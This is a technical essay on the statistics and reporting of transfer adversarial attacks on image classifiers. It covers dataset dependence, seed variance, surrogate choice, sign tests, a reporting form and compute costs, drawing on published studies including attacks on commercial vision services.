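A study of only one dataset would have produced a rule that depended on which dataset it used. On CIFAR-10, an attacker should match the target's classes but avoid its training data, while on CIFAR-100 the attacker should do the reverse.

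### Could the differences be noise?

For CIFAR-100, Richards and colleagues combined five levels of shared classes with five levels of shared data and ran each of the 25 settings five times. They don't say whether they correlated the 25 averages or the 125 single runs. If they used the averages, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.31 runs from −0.63 to 0.10. This includes zero, so shared classes might not matter on CIFAR-100.

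But this interval is probably too wide, because it treats everything except shared classes as noise, including the effect of shared data. Shared data accounts for 0.81², or 66%, of the variance. If every level of shared classes occurs with every level of shared data, dividing the correlation by √(1 − 0.81²) removes that effect. The result is −0.53, with an interval from −0.77 to −0.15. For Mini-ImageNet, the same adjustment raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.38, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.68. The two datasets therefore probably do differ.

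A correlation also describes only a straight-line trend, so the correlations don't show the peaks in attack success. On CIFAR-10, success was highest when the models shared half of their classes. On Mini-ImageNet, it reached 35% when they shared half of the classes and three quarters of the data, which was higher than in any neighbouring setting.

### Is the dataset the cause?

Richards and colleagues matched the size of the network to the size of the dataset, and they changed the training as well.

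| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 84 × 84 |
| Output classes per model | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs of training | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Batch size | 12 | 12 | 128 | 128 |

The datasets fall into the same two pairs whether they are grouped by number of classes, length of training or batch size. Shared data correlated strongly with success only in the pair trained for 200 epochs. Longer training may be the reason, because it gives a network more opportunity to memorize particular images, and networks that have memorized the same images could share more weaknesses. Training the CIFAR-10 models for 200 epochs with the larger batch size would test this. If their correlation of −0.43 became positive, the training would be a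 more likely explanation for the difference between the pairs than the images.

Two of their other conclusions rest on fewer datasets. They found that adversarial training could lower the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points when the models shared few classes. That result comes from Mini-ImageNet alone. They tested masked PGD on CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and part of ImageNet, but report no masked results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where success depended most on the number of shared classes.

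### One perturbation on eight datasets

A cleaner comparison keeps the networks the same and changes only the images and labels. CLIP models allow this because they classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so they need no retraining for new classes. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single perturbation on ImageNet images with a pool of 16 CLIP surrogates. They then added it, with a budget of 12/255, to every image in eight datasets. The table gives the attack's average success rates over nine other CLIP models, along with those of the best versions of two older attacks, C-PGC and Meta-UAP.

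| Dataset | X-Transfer | C-PGC | Meta-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 82.9% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89.3% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 63.7% | 79.3% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 74.8% | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet | 56.0% | 40.4% | 30.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 38.1% | 28.5% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50.7% | 37.9% | 28.4% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.8% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
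| Average | 69.2% | 51.6% | 50.8% |

X-Transfer's success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points across the datasets. Part of this spread comes from defining success rate as the share of the target's clean accuracy that the attack removes. Suppose an attack reduces every target to guessing. If clean accuracy was 90% on ten classes, the success rate is (90 − 10)/90, or 89%. If it was 70% on a hundred classes, the success rate is (70 − 1)/70, or 99%. The 11-point gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could therefore arise even if the perturbation were equally damaging on both.

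The success rate is 40 points lower on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, and image size may be part of the reason. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images only 32, so the models have less detail to work with on CIFAR-10. GTSRB, which also has a high success rate, contains many small images too. The number of classes cannot explain the gap, because STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes and share nine of them. Shrinking the STL-10 images to 32 pixels and repeating the attack would show how much image size matters.

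The ranking of the two older attacks also depends on the dataset. Meta-UAP beats C-PGC on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. It wins by 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 but loses by 9.5 points on ImageNet.

Jiang and Chen took more care than most to find out where their result stops holding. Their rule uses a surrogate's gradients to decide whether an attack should include random resizing. On ImageNet, it correctly predicted whether resizing would help or hurt for all seven held-out surrogates. They had also named CIFAR-100 in advance as a test of the rule's scope. There, the rule was right for only three of seven surrogates, because resizing had little effect.

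The dataset may not be the only reason the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results differ, because the surrogates and the type of target also changed. All the CIFAR-100 targets were adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, resizing lowered one robust surrogate's score by 6.8 points against a standard target but barely changed it against a robust one. The small effect on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from its targets rather than its images.

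Results on different datasets sometimes agree, but a study can show this only by testing more than one. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) tested combinations of image transformations on ImageNet-style images and CIFAR-10. It reports consistent findings on both and presents mainly the ImageNet results.

### Why more seeds cannot help

Suppose a study tests an attack on n datasets with k runs on each. If V_D is the variance between datasets and V_W the variance between runs on the same dataset, the variance of the overall average is

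V_D/n + V_W/(n·k).

More runs shrink only the second term. With one dataset, the first term stays at V_D, the variance between datasets, however many seeds, surrogates or images the study uses. If the standard deviation between datasets is 20 points, as it was for X-Transfer, a thousand runs on one dataset still leave a standard error of 20 points for a claim about datasets in general.

A study that uses one dataset cannot estimate how much results vary between datasets, because calculating that variance from n datasets means dividing by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1. Its error bars therefore leave out this variation.

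V_D depends on the claim. X-Transfer's success rate varies greatly across datasets, but its lead over C-PGC stays between 12.8 and 23.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between C-PGC and Meta-UAP averages 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 9.7. One dataset would have been enough to identify the stronger attack in the first comparison but not in the second, and a researcher with only one dataset couldn't have known which case applied.

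The formula also assumes that the datasets are a random sample, but researchers choose them by hand. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source collection, and STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so the eight datasets probably provide less information than eight unrelated ones would.

### A thousand images from 2017

Many current papers rely mainly on the same 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, which come from a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for having people judge adversarial images, says the field predominantly uses these images. There seems to be no count of the papers that use them, but large benchmarks are among them. Wang and colleagues compare more than a hundred attacks on these images alone, and Zheng and colleagues use them to rank 30 transfer attacks on ImageNet models. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier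 work in using them for its main experiments. *IDATA* (2026) calls them a standard benchmark, though it adds datasets of birds and cars. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.

The competition's organizers collected new pictures so that entrants would be unlikely to overfit to a well-known dataset (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). They released 1,000 images for developing attacks and defences, and scored the final entries on 5,000 others that they kept secret. Researchers now report their final results on the development images, which is not the use the organizers had in mind.

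Some papers also describe the set wrongly. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* states that the images come from the 2012 ImageNet collection, but Kurakin and colleagues say the images had never appeared in a public dataset. The source matters because a network may respond differently to images it was trained on.

The main risk is that researchers tune their attacks to these images, even unintentionally. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good versions of an attack, and any two versions have different outcomes on 10% of the 1,000 images. The best of the 20 will then score about 1.3 points above its true success rate, on average. If a paper compares this version with an older attack that nobody tuned, it will typically show an improvement of about 1.3 points that would disappear on new images. The next paper may build on this version and select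 again using the same images.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the published progress comes from such tuning. Tuning can't explain leads of 20 points. Zheng and colleagues also concluded from their five random sets of 1,000 images that one such set reliably reflects how well an attack performs, which suggests that results depend little on which images are drawn. They describe this as a test of whether results generalize "across different datasets", but all five sets came from ImageNet. An attack tuned to ImageNet's image size or number of classes would do equally well on all of them.

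A larger sample from one dataset still doesn't show whether a result holds on others. *NAT* (2025), which trains networks to produce perturbations, uses 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set for its main evaluation. Fenaux and colleagues also use 5,000 ImageNet images, but they add a second dataset by testing on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### The case for a shared benchmark

Papers are easier to compare when they use the same images. Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard framework has led to biased assessments. When they tested attacks under identical conditions, some newer methods failed to beat established ones. This would have been harder to notice if each attack had been tested on a different set of images.

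The other argument for using a single dataset is computing time. Researchers can download many trained ImageNet classifiers, but for a less common dataset they may have to train the models themselves. Richards and colleagues used about 310 GPU hours to train models on CIFAR-100 and another 3,700 to run the masked attacks. They estimated that the full study on ImageNet would take about 40,000 hours, or four and a half years on a single GPU.

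These are good reasons to keep a shared benchmark, but they don't make it sufficient for a general conclusion, because any peculiarity of its images affects every paper in the same direction. *SCOOTER* avoids this dataset partly because some pictures have watermarks or look altered. Adding a second dataset need not take much work. Fenaux and colleagues found dozens of trained CIFAR-10 models to download, and Huang and colleagues covered eight datasets without training a classifier for any of them.

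Organizers can also protect a benchmark against tuning. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) planned to collect 5,000 new images, publish 500 for development, divide 4,000 into eight sets for intermediate evaluations, and hold back the last 500 for the final evaluation. Entrants who tuned their methods to one intermediate set would gain little on the next. A permanent benchmark could work similarly if someone ran the submitted attacks on hidden images and replaced the images from time to time.

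### Comparing attacks over several datasets

Papers should report results separately for each dataset, because an average can hide that one attack leads on some datasets and trails on others. C-PGC and Meta-UAP average 51.6% and 50.8% across eight datasets, but on most of them one leads the other by more than 5 points. A change in success rate is also hard to compare between datasets if the attack already succeeds on 95% of images in one and 30% in another.

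Signs and ranks avoid this problem. The sign test counts the datasets on which attack A beats attack B. If neither were better in general, each would be equally likely to win on any dataset. X-Transfer beats C-PGC on all eight datasets, and the probability of either attack winning all eight by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. C-PGC beats Meta-UAP on five of eight, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 0.73. With more than two attacks, researchers can rank them within each dataset and compare their average ranks.

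Few papers use enough datasets for the sign test to detect a difference between two attacks. The table shows the smallest p-value the test can give, which occurs when one attack wins on every dataset.

| Number of datasets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

An attack that wins on every dataset needs at least six of them to pass the usual 5% level. With eight datasets, a single loss raises the p-value to 0.07. An attack that is truly better on 80% of all datasets has only a 17% chance of winning on all eight. Detecting this advantage four times out of five would take about 20 datasets.

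The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the ranked sizes of the differences, but it has the same smallest p-values. A t interval for the average difference has no such limit, but it is very wide with few datasets. If an attack leads by 10 points on one dataset and 14 on another, the average lead is 12 points, with a 95% interval from −13 to 37.

Testing more combinations of models and attacks does not make up for having few datasets. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, crosses four datasets with five perturbation budgets, seven attacks, and every pairing of surrogate and target within two families of architectures, for a total of 3,500 configurations. Because the same architectures appear with every dataset, a difference between datasets cannot come from a change of architecture. However, a claim about medical images in general would still rest on a sample of four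 datasets.

A significance test across two or three datasets can't establish a general rule, but a paper can report exactly where its result held. Jiang and Chen limit their main claim to ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and surrogates with one kind of adversarial training, and they report that it failed on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues' results support a similarly limited claim, that sharing more classes went with more successful attacks on two ten-class datasets with short training and slightly less successful ones on CIFAR-100 with long training.

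## What should a paper on transfer attacks report?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, re-tested 23 transfer attacks from 2018 to 2023 and found no statistical analysis in any of the papers that introduced them. They repeated their experiment five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results every time because they use no random numbers, and the other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their findings are stable, but the repeats measured only the attacks' own randomness. The images and networks must have stayed the same across runs, or the sixteen attacks would not have given identical results.

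Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and similarly criticized evaluations for ignoring how success varies across images and tasks. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark itself uses one dataset of 1,000 images and usually one ResNet-50 surrogate, with one number per attack and target.

The next table lists the designs of eight studies from 2025 and 2026. The studies are a convenience sample, so the table shows which designs researchers use but not how common each one is.

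| Study | Test images | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,000 | 4 surrogates; the same 4 and a transformer as targets |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 500 per test | One ResNet-50 surrogate in the standard setting |
| *Perspective-Invariant Attack* | 1,000 ImageNet-style, 1,000 CIFAR-10 | 8 networks for the first set, mainly 3 for the second |
| *IDATA* | 1,000 ImageNet-style, plus birds and cars | 11 undefended targets |
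| Awad and colleagues | 2,000 | 4 surrogates and 8 targets per comparison |
| *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* | 2,000 | 60, each as surrogate and target |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 5,000 ImageNet, 10,000 CIFAR-10 | 181 in total |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Full test sets of four medical datasets | 7 architectures, each as surrogate and target |

Some recent studies report error bars, including studies by Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Korgialas and colleagues, and Jiang and Chen, as well as the study of 60 deepfake detectors. But none of these error bars includes the variation from retraining a network.

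Other papers explain why they have no error bars. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), which uses one dataset and one surrogate architecture, cites hardware and time constraints. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) gives this reason: "Because of the huge computing cost."

### What one conference asks for

That line answers the checklist that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, attaches to every paper. The checklist asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. Authors should explain how they calculated the error bars and say whether these show the standard deviation or the standard error. They may answer "no" if they justify it, and the *paper information checklist* gives the need for too much computation as an example of a proper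 justification.

Recht (2025), in *Standard Error of What Now*, calls the growth of these rules "statistics creep". The 2023 version asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The 2024 version also asked them to state which factors of variability the error bars capture. Recht accepts that checking whether a result is stable can be useful, but objects to the longer list of rules.

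For transfer attacks, the 2024 addition is the most useful part. Without it, a paper on a deterministic attack could report a standard deviation of zero over five seeds and satisfy every other item. Naming the factor would reveal that the five runs were identical.

### Which number fits which decision?

The invented results below are success rates, in percent, for two attacks on the same target. The researcher trained five surrogates with different seeds and ran both attacks from each one on the same 1,000 images.

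| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 52 | 58 | 49 | 61 | 55 | 55.0 | 4.7 |
| Older attack | 50 | 53 | 47 | 56 | 54 | 52.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Readers need the last row to tell which attack is better. The average difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3. Treating the attacks as separate experiments would give an interval from −3.2 to 9.2, because each attack's rate varies much more between surrogates than the difference does.

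An interval does not correct for an unfair comparison, though. Zhao and colleagues found that variance tuning beat the Diverse Inputs Method by 68.6% to 65.4% when variance tuning used 20 random copies of the image per step and the Diverse Inputs Method used one. When both used 20, the Diverse Inputs Method won by 76.5% to 68.6%. Suya and colleagues recommend giving attacks equal running time rather than an equal number of steps, since attackers usually care about time.

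An attacker with only one attempt has a different problem. Richards and colleagues assume that the attacker needs some minimum success rate and gets a single chance, because a failed campaign alerts the defender. They advise such an attacker to plan for the lower tail of the results. If the results are normally distributed, a new surrogate will do better than the following limit 95% of the time:

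mean − t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs and t is 2.13 for five runs. This gives 43.9% for the new attack and 43.7% for the older one. The new attack's lead nearly disappears because its results vary more. Using the lower end of the 95% interval for the new attack's mean, 49.1%, would make the attacker too optimistic, since that interval describes an average over many surrogates.

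Attackers who doubt that results are normally distributed can use the lowest observed result instead. The next run has a one-in-six chance of falling below the lowest of five earlier runs, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 earlier runs. Neither method accounts for the sampling error from the attacker's own choice of images.

### The strongest attack on a defender

A defender can't choose the attacker's surrogate, so the strongest result over plausible surrogates matters more than the average. According to the deepfake study, a low success rate from one surrogate, or from an average over many, can hide weaknesses that other surrogates expose.

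But the maximum rises with the number of surrogates a researcher tries. In the invented example, the new attack succeeds 55% of the time with one surrogate picked at random. The better of two averages 58%, and the best of all five is 61%. If the results are normally distributed, the best of 20 would average about 64% and the best of 100 about 67%. A target can therefore look weaker because someone tested it with more surrogates. Papers should report how many surrogates they tried and, ideally, the average maximum for one, two, five and ten of them.

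The effect is stronger when the researcher picks the best surrogate for each image, which raised one attack's success rate from 7.2% to 91.9% in the deepfake study. If each attempt independently had a 7.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 31% after five attempts and 99% after 59. The 91.9% figure matters to a defender whose attacker can try many images, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker who can submit only one.

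Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that defenders test more than two surrogates, including at least one similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. They reason that similar networks probably share many weaknesses, so testing only those would miss attacks from dissimilar ones. They add that five or more surrogates would give better coverage.

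Cox and Bunzel measure how similar two networks are with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The defender runs the same inputs through both networks and records, for each, which inputs produce similar internal activity. CKA compares the two patterns and gives a score from 0 to 1. Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar if it scores above about 0.55 and as dissimilar if it scores below about 0.35.

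Mixing similar and dissimilar surrogates is sensible, but Cox and Bunzel give no experiments to support the proposal. They report that most CNNs have CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, so few would meet either threshold. Three surrogates are also too few to estimate a maximum. A defender should also include a mildly robust surrogate, whatever its CKA score, because such surrogates can transfer far better than standard ones.

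### A check on commercial services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* is the largest test of whether laboratory conclusions hold outside the laboratory. It attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For object recognition, it applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to 200 images each, which gave 36,000 adversarial images. It made another 36,000 for classifying faces by gender, which Google's service did not offer.

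Measuring success was harder than in the laboratory because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's. The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label passed a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

With ResNet surrogates, the average success rate for object recognition was 23% on Google, 19% on Baidu, 7% on Amazon and 6% on Alibaba. The choice of service explained 65% of the variance in success rates between settings, and the choice of attack another 24%. Pretraining and changes to the surrogate's training data together explained only 1%. An average over the four services would have hidden the differences between them, which were the largest effect in the study.

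Of the six earlier conclusions the study checked, one held, two held in part and three failed. FGSM, which takes a single large step, transferred better than PGD, as it had in laboratory tests. But no surrogate architecture was best in general, and simpler surrogates were not reliably better. Pretraining the surrogate made untargeted attacks on objects slightly weaker and targeted ones slightly stronger, which is a problem for any single measure of similarity, including CKA.

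One of the new conclusions illustrates why the number of trained networks matters. Attacks from a VGG-16 surrogate succeeded 7.8 points more often than attacks from VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. The study concludes that a medium depth is best, with a p-value below 0.001. However, it appears to have used only one network per depth, so the p-value was calculated as if results from the same VGG-16 weights were independent evidence about depth. This particular VGG-16 may have been a good surrogate for reasons other than its depth, and the only way to find out is to train more networks of each depth.

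The study also shows why papers need random noise as a control. The researchers moved every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of the brightness range, and drew new noise until the image fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. This method used no gradients but succeeded on 39% of images on Google, 37% on Baidu, 25% on Alibaba and 17% on Amazon. Each rate is higher than the average for the real attacks on that service, though several of those attacks make much smaller changes, so the comparison isn't like for like.

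Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google's service, and plain PGD succeeded on 55% of images. They counted any change in the top label as a success, so this figure isn't comparable with the 23% above. They tested 100 images per attack, which gives each rate a standard error of about 5 points. Sixteen of the 24 attack versions scored between 59% and 68%, too close to rank. The best version scored 94%, clearly ahead of most others.

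### A reporting form

The following form is filled in for the invented study with five surrogates, which also tested three further targets.

| Entry | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Claim | Against this target, the new attack beats the older one when the attacker trains a ResNet-18 |
| Images | 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images that all four targets label correctly |
| Measure | Share of the 1,000 adversarial images with any wrong label |
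| Attack settings | Budget of 8/255, 10 steps, one gradient per step for both attacks; running time of each |
| What each run redraws | The surrogate's initial weights, data order and augmentation; the attack's random numbers |
| What stays fixed | Images, training data, surrogate architecture, all four targets, type of GPU |
| Number of draws | 5 surrogates, 1 attack seed for each, 1 set of images, 1 trained network per target |
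| Mean success rate | New attack 55.0%, older attack 52.0% |
| Standard deviation between surrogates | 4.7 and 3.5 points |
| Standard error of the mean | 2.1 and 1.6 points |
| Paired difference | 3.0 points, 95% interval 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Lowest and highest run | 49% and 61%; 47% and 56% |
| Random noise of the same size | 6% |
| Separate results | All 20 surrogate–target pairs for each attack |
| Released files | Outcome for every image, adversarial images, seeds, code |
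| Scope | This target and these images; not a retrained target, new images or another dataset |

The claim in the last row is narrow because the interval comes from runs that share their images and target. To support a broader claim, a paper has to redraw the images or the target between runs, or resample the images to add their uncertainty to the interval. For a commercial service, the form should also give the dates of the queries, since the owner can replace the model at any time.

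Releasing the outcome for every image takes almost no storage. Two attacks, five surrogates, four targets and 1,000 images produce 40,000 successes or failures, which fit in 5 kilobytes. Readers can then calculate the paired difference, the lower tail or the maximum, even if the paper printed only the mean. The deepfake study released both its complete pairwise results and 240,000 adversarial images, which others can try on new detectors.

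Not every paper needs the same amount of work. A small study can use the low-cost version below if it limits its claim.

| | Low-cost version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 5 public networks | 10 newly trained networks for each of 3 architectures |
| Targets | 5 other public networks | 10 newly trained networks for each of 3 architectures |
| Images | The same 1,000 for every network | 1,000 for every network, then a repeat with new images |
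| Attack seeds | 2 for one surrogate, to check whether they matter | 2 for each surrogate |
| Datasets | 1, which the claim names | 2 or more, with separate results; at least 6 for a general claim |
| New networks to train | None | 60 per dataset |
| Suitable claim | How the attacks compare on these networks | What an attacker who trains one of these surrogates can expect, including the lower tail |

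### The cost of repeated runs

Richards and colleagues used 312.5 GPU hours to train networks for CIFAR-100. This covered five rounds of the experiment, each with 25 surrogates and 25 targets, at 1.25 hours per network.

Their estimate of about 40,000 hours for ImageNet consists of 11,100 for five rounds with ordinary PGD and 29,900 for five rounds with masked PGD. Few university groups could run that much computation. A single round would still take about 8,000 hours, so the size of the experiment and the masked attack cause most of the difficulty, and repetition adds to it.

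On CIFAR-100, the masked attacks took about 3,700 hours, nearly twelve times as long as all the training, including the repeats. Some of the remaining work was avoidable, since Richards and colleagues ran ordinary PGD for 1,000 steps but found 100 sufficient in most cases. They also suggest that a defender who only needs a lower bound could run masked PGD for one case, with few shared classes and no shared data. They estimate that testing every combination would take at least 20 times as much computation.

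The time needed to repeat an attack depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues timed several transfer attacks on an L40 GPU with a ResNet-50 surrogate. PI-FGSM, a relative of PGD, took 0.09 seconds per image, so five runs on 1,000 images would take under 8 minutes. ACA, which changes images with a diffusion model, took 115 seconds per image, so the same runs would take about 160 hours. Computing time is a fair reason not to repeat ACA, but not PI-FGSM, unless the obstacle is training the surrogates.

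Researchers can train fewer networks by testing every surrogate against every target. Ten surrogates and ten targets give 100 pairs from 20 networks, which take 25 GPU hours to train at the CIFAR-100 rate. Training a new surrogate and target for each pair would take 250 GPU hours.

These 100 pairs carry less information than 100 independent pairs, because each network appears in ten of them. Suppose the surrogate's seed and the target's seed each contribute a standard deviation of 1 point, and the match between the two networks contributes a further standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the standard error of the average, ignoring variation from the choice of images.

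| Design | Networks to train | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 separate pairs | 20 | 10 | 0.77 points |
| 10 surrogates, each against 10 targets | 20 | 100 | 0.49 points |
| 100 separate pairs | 200 | 100 | 0.24 points |

Testing every surrogate against every target reduces the error by more than a third compared with using ten separate pairs, and requires no extra training. It also shows whether the variation comes from the surrogates, the targets or particular pairings, which separate pairs cannot show.

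A similar design works for class overlap. Richards and colleagues trained new networks for every experiment to control how much data the two models shared. A researcher could instead reuse networks across comparisons by dividing the 100 classes into four blocks of 25 and training one surrogate and one target on each of the six pairs of blocks. The surrogates would use one half of the training images and the targets the other, so no surrogate would share training images with a target. These 12 networks would take about 15 GPU hours and give 36 surrogate–target pairs, of which 6 share all their classes, 24 share half and 6 share none. Dividing the classes again at random would provide a second draw.

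Public networks, such as the defended CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues used, need no training. Their spread is a poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds, because the networks also differ in architecture and training method, and people tend to publish their better models. But many attackers download a surrogate instead of training one, and for them the spread over public networks is the relevant one.
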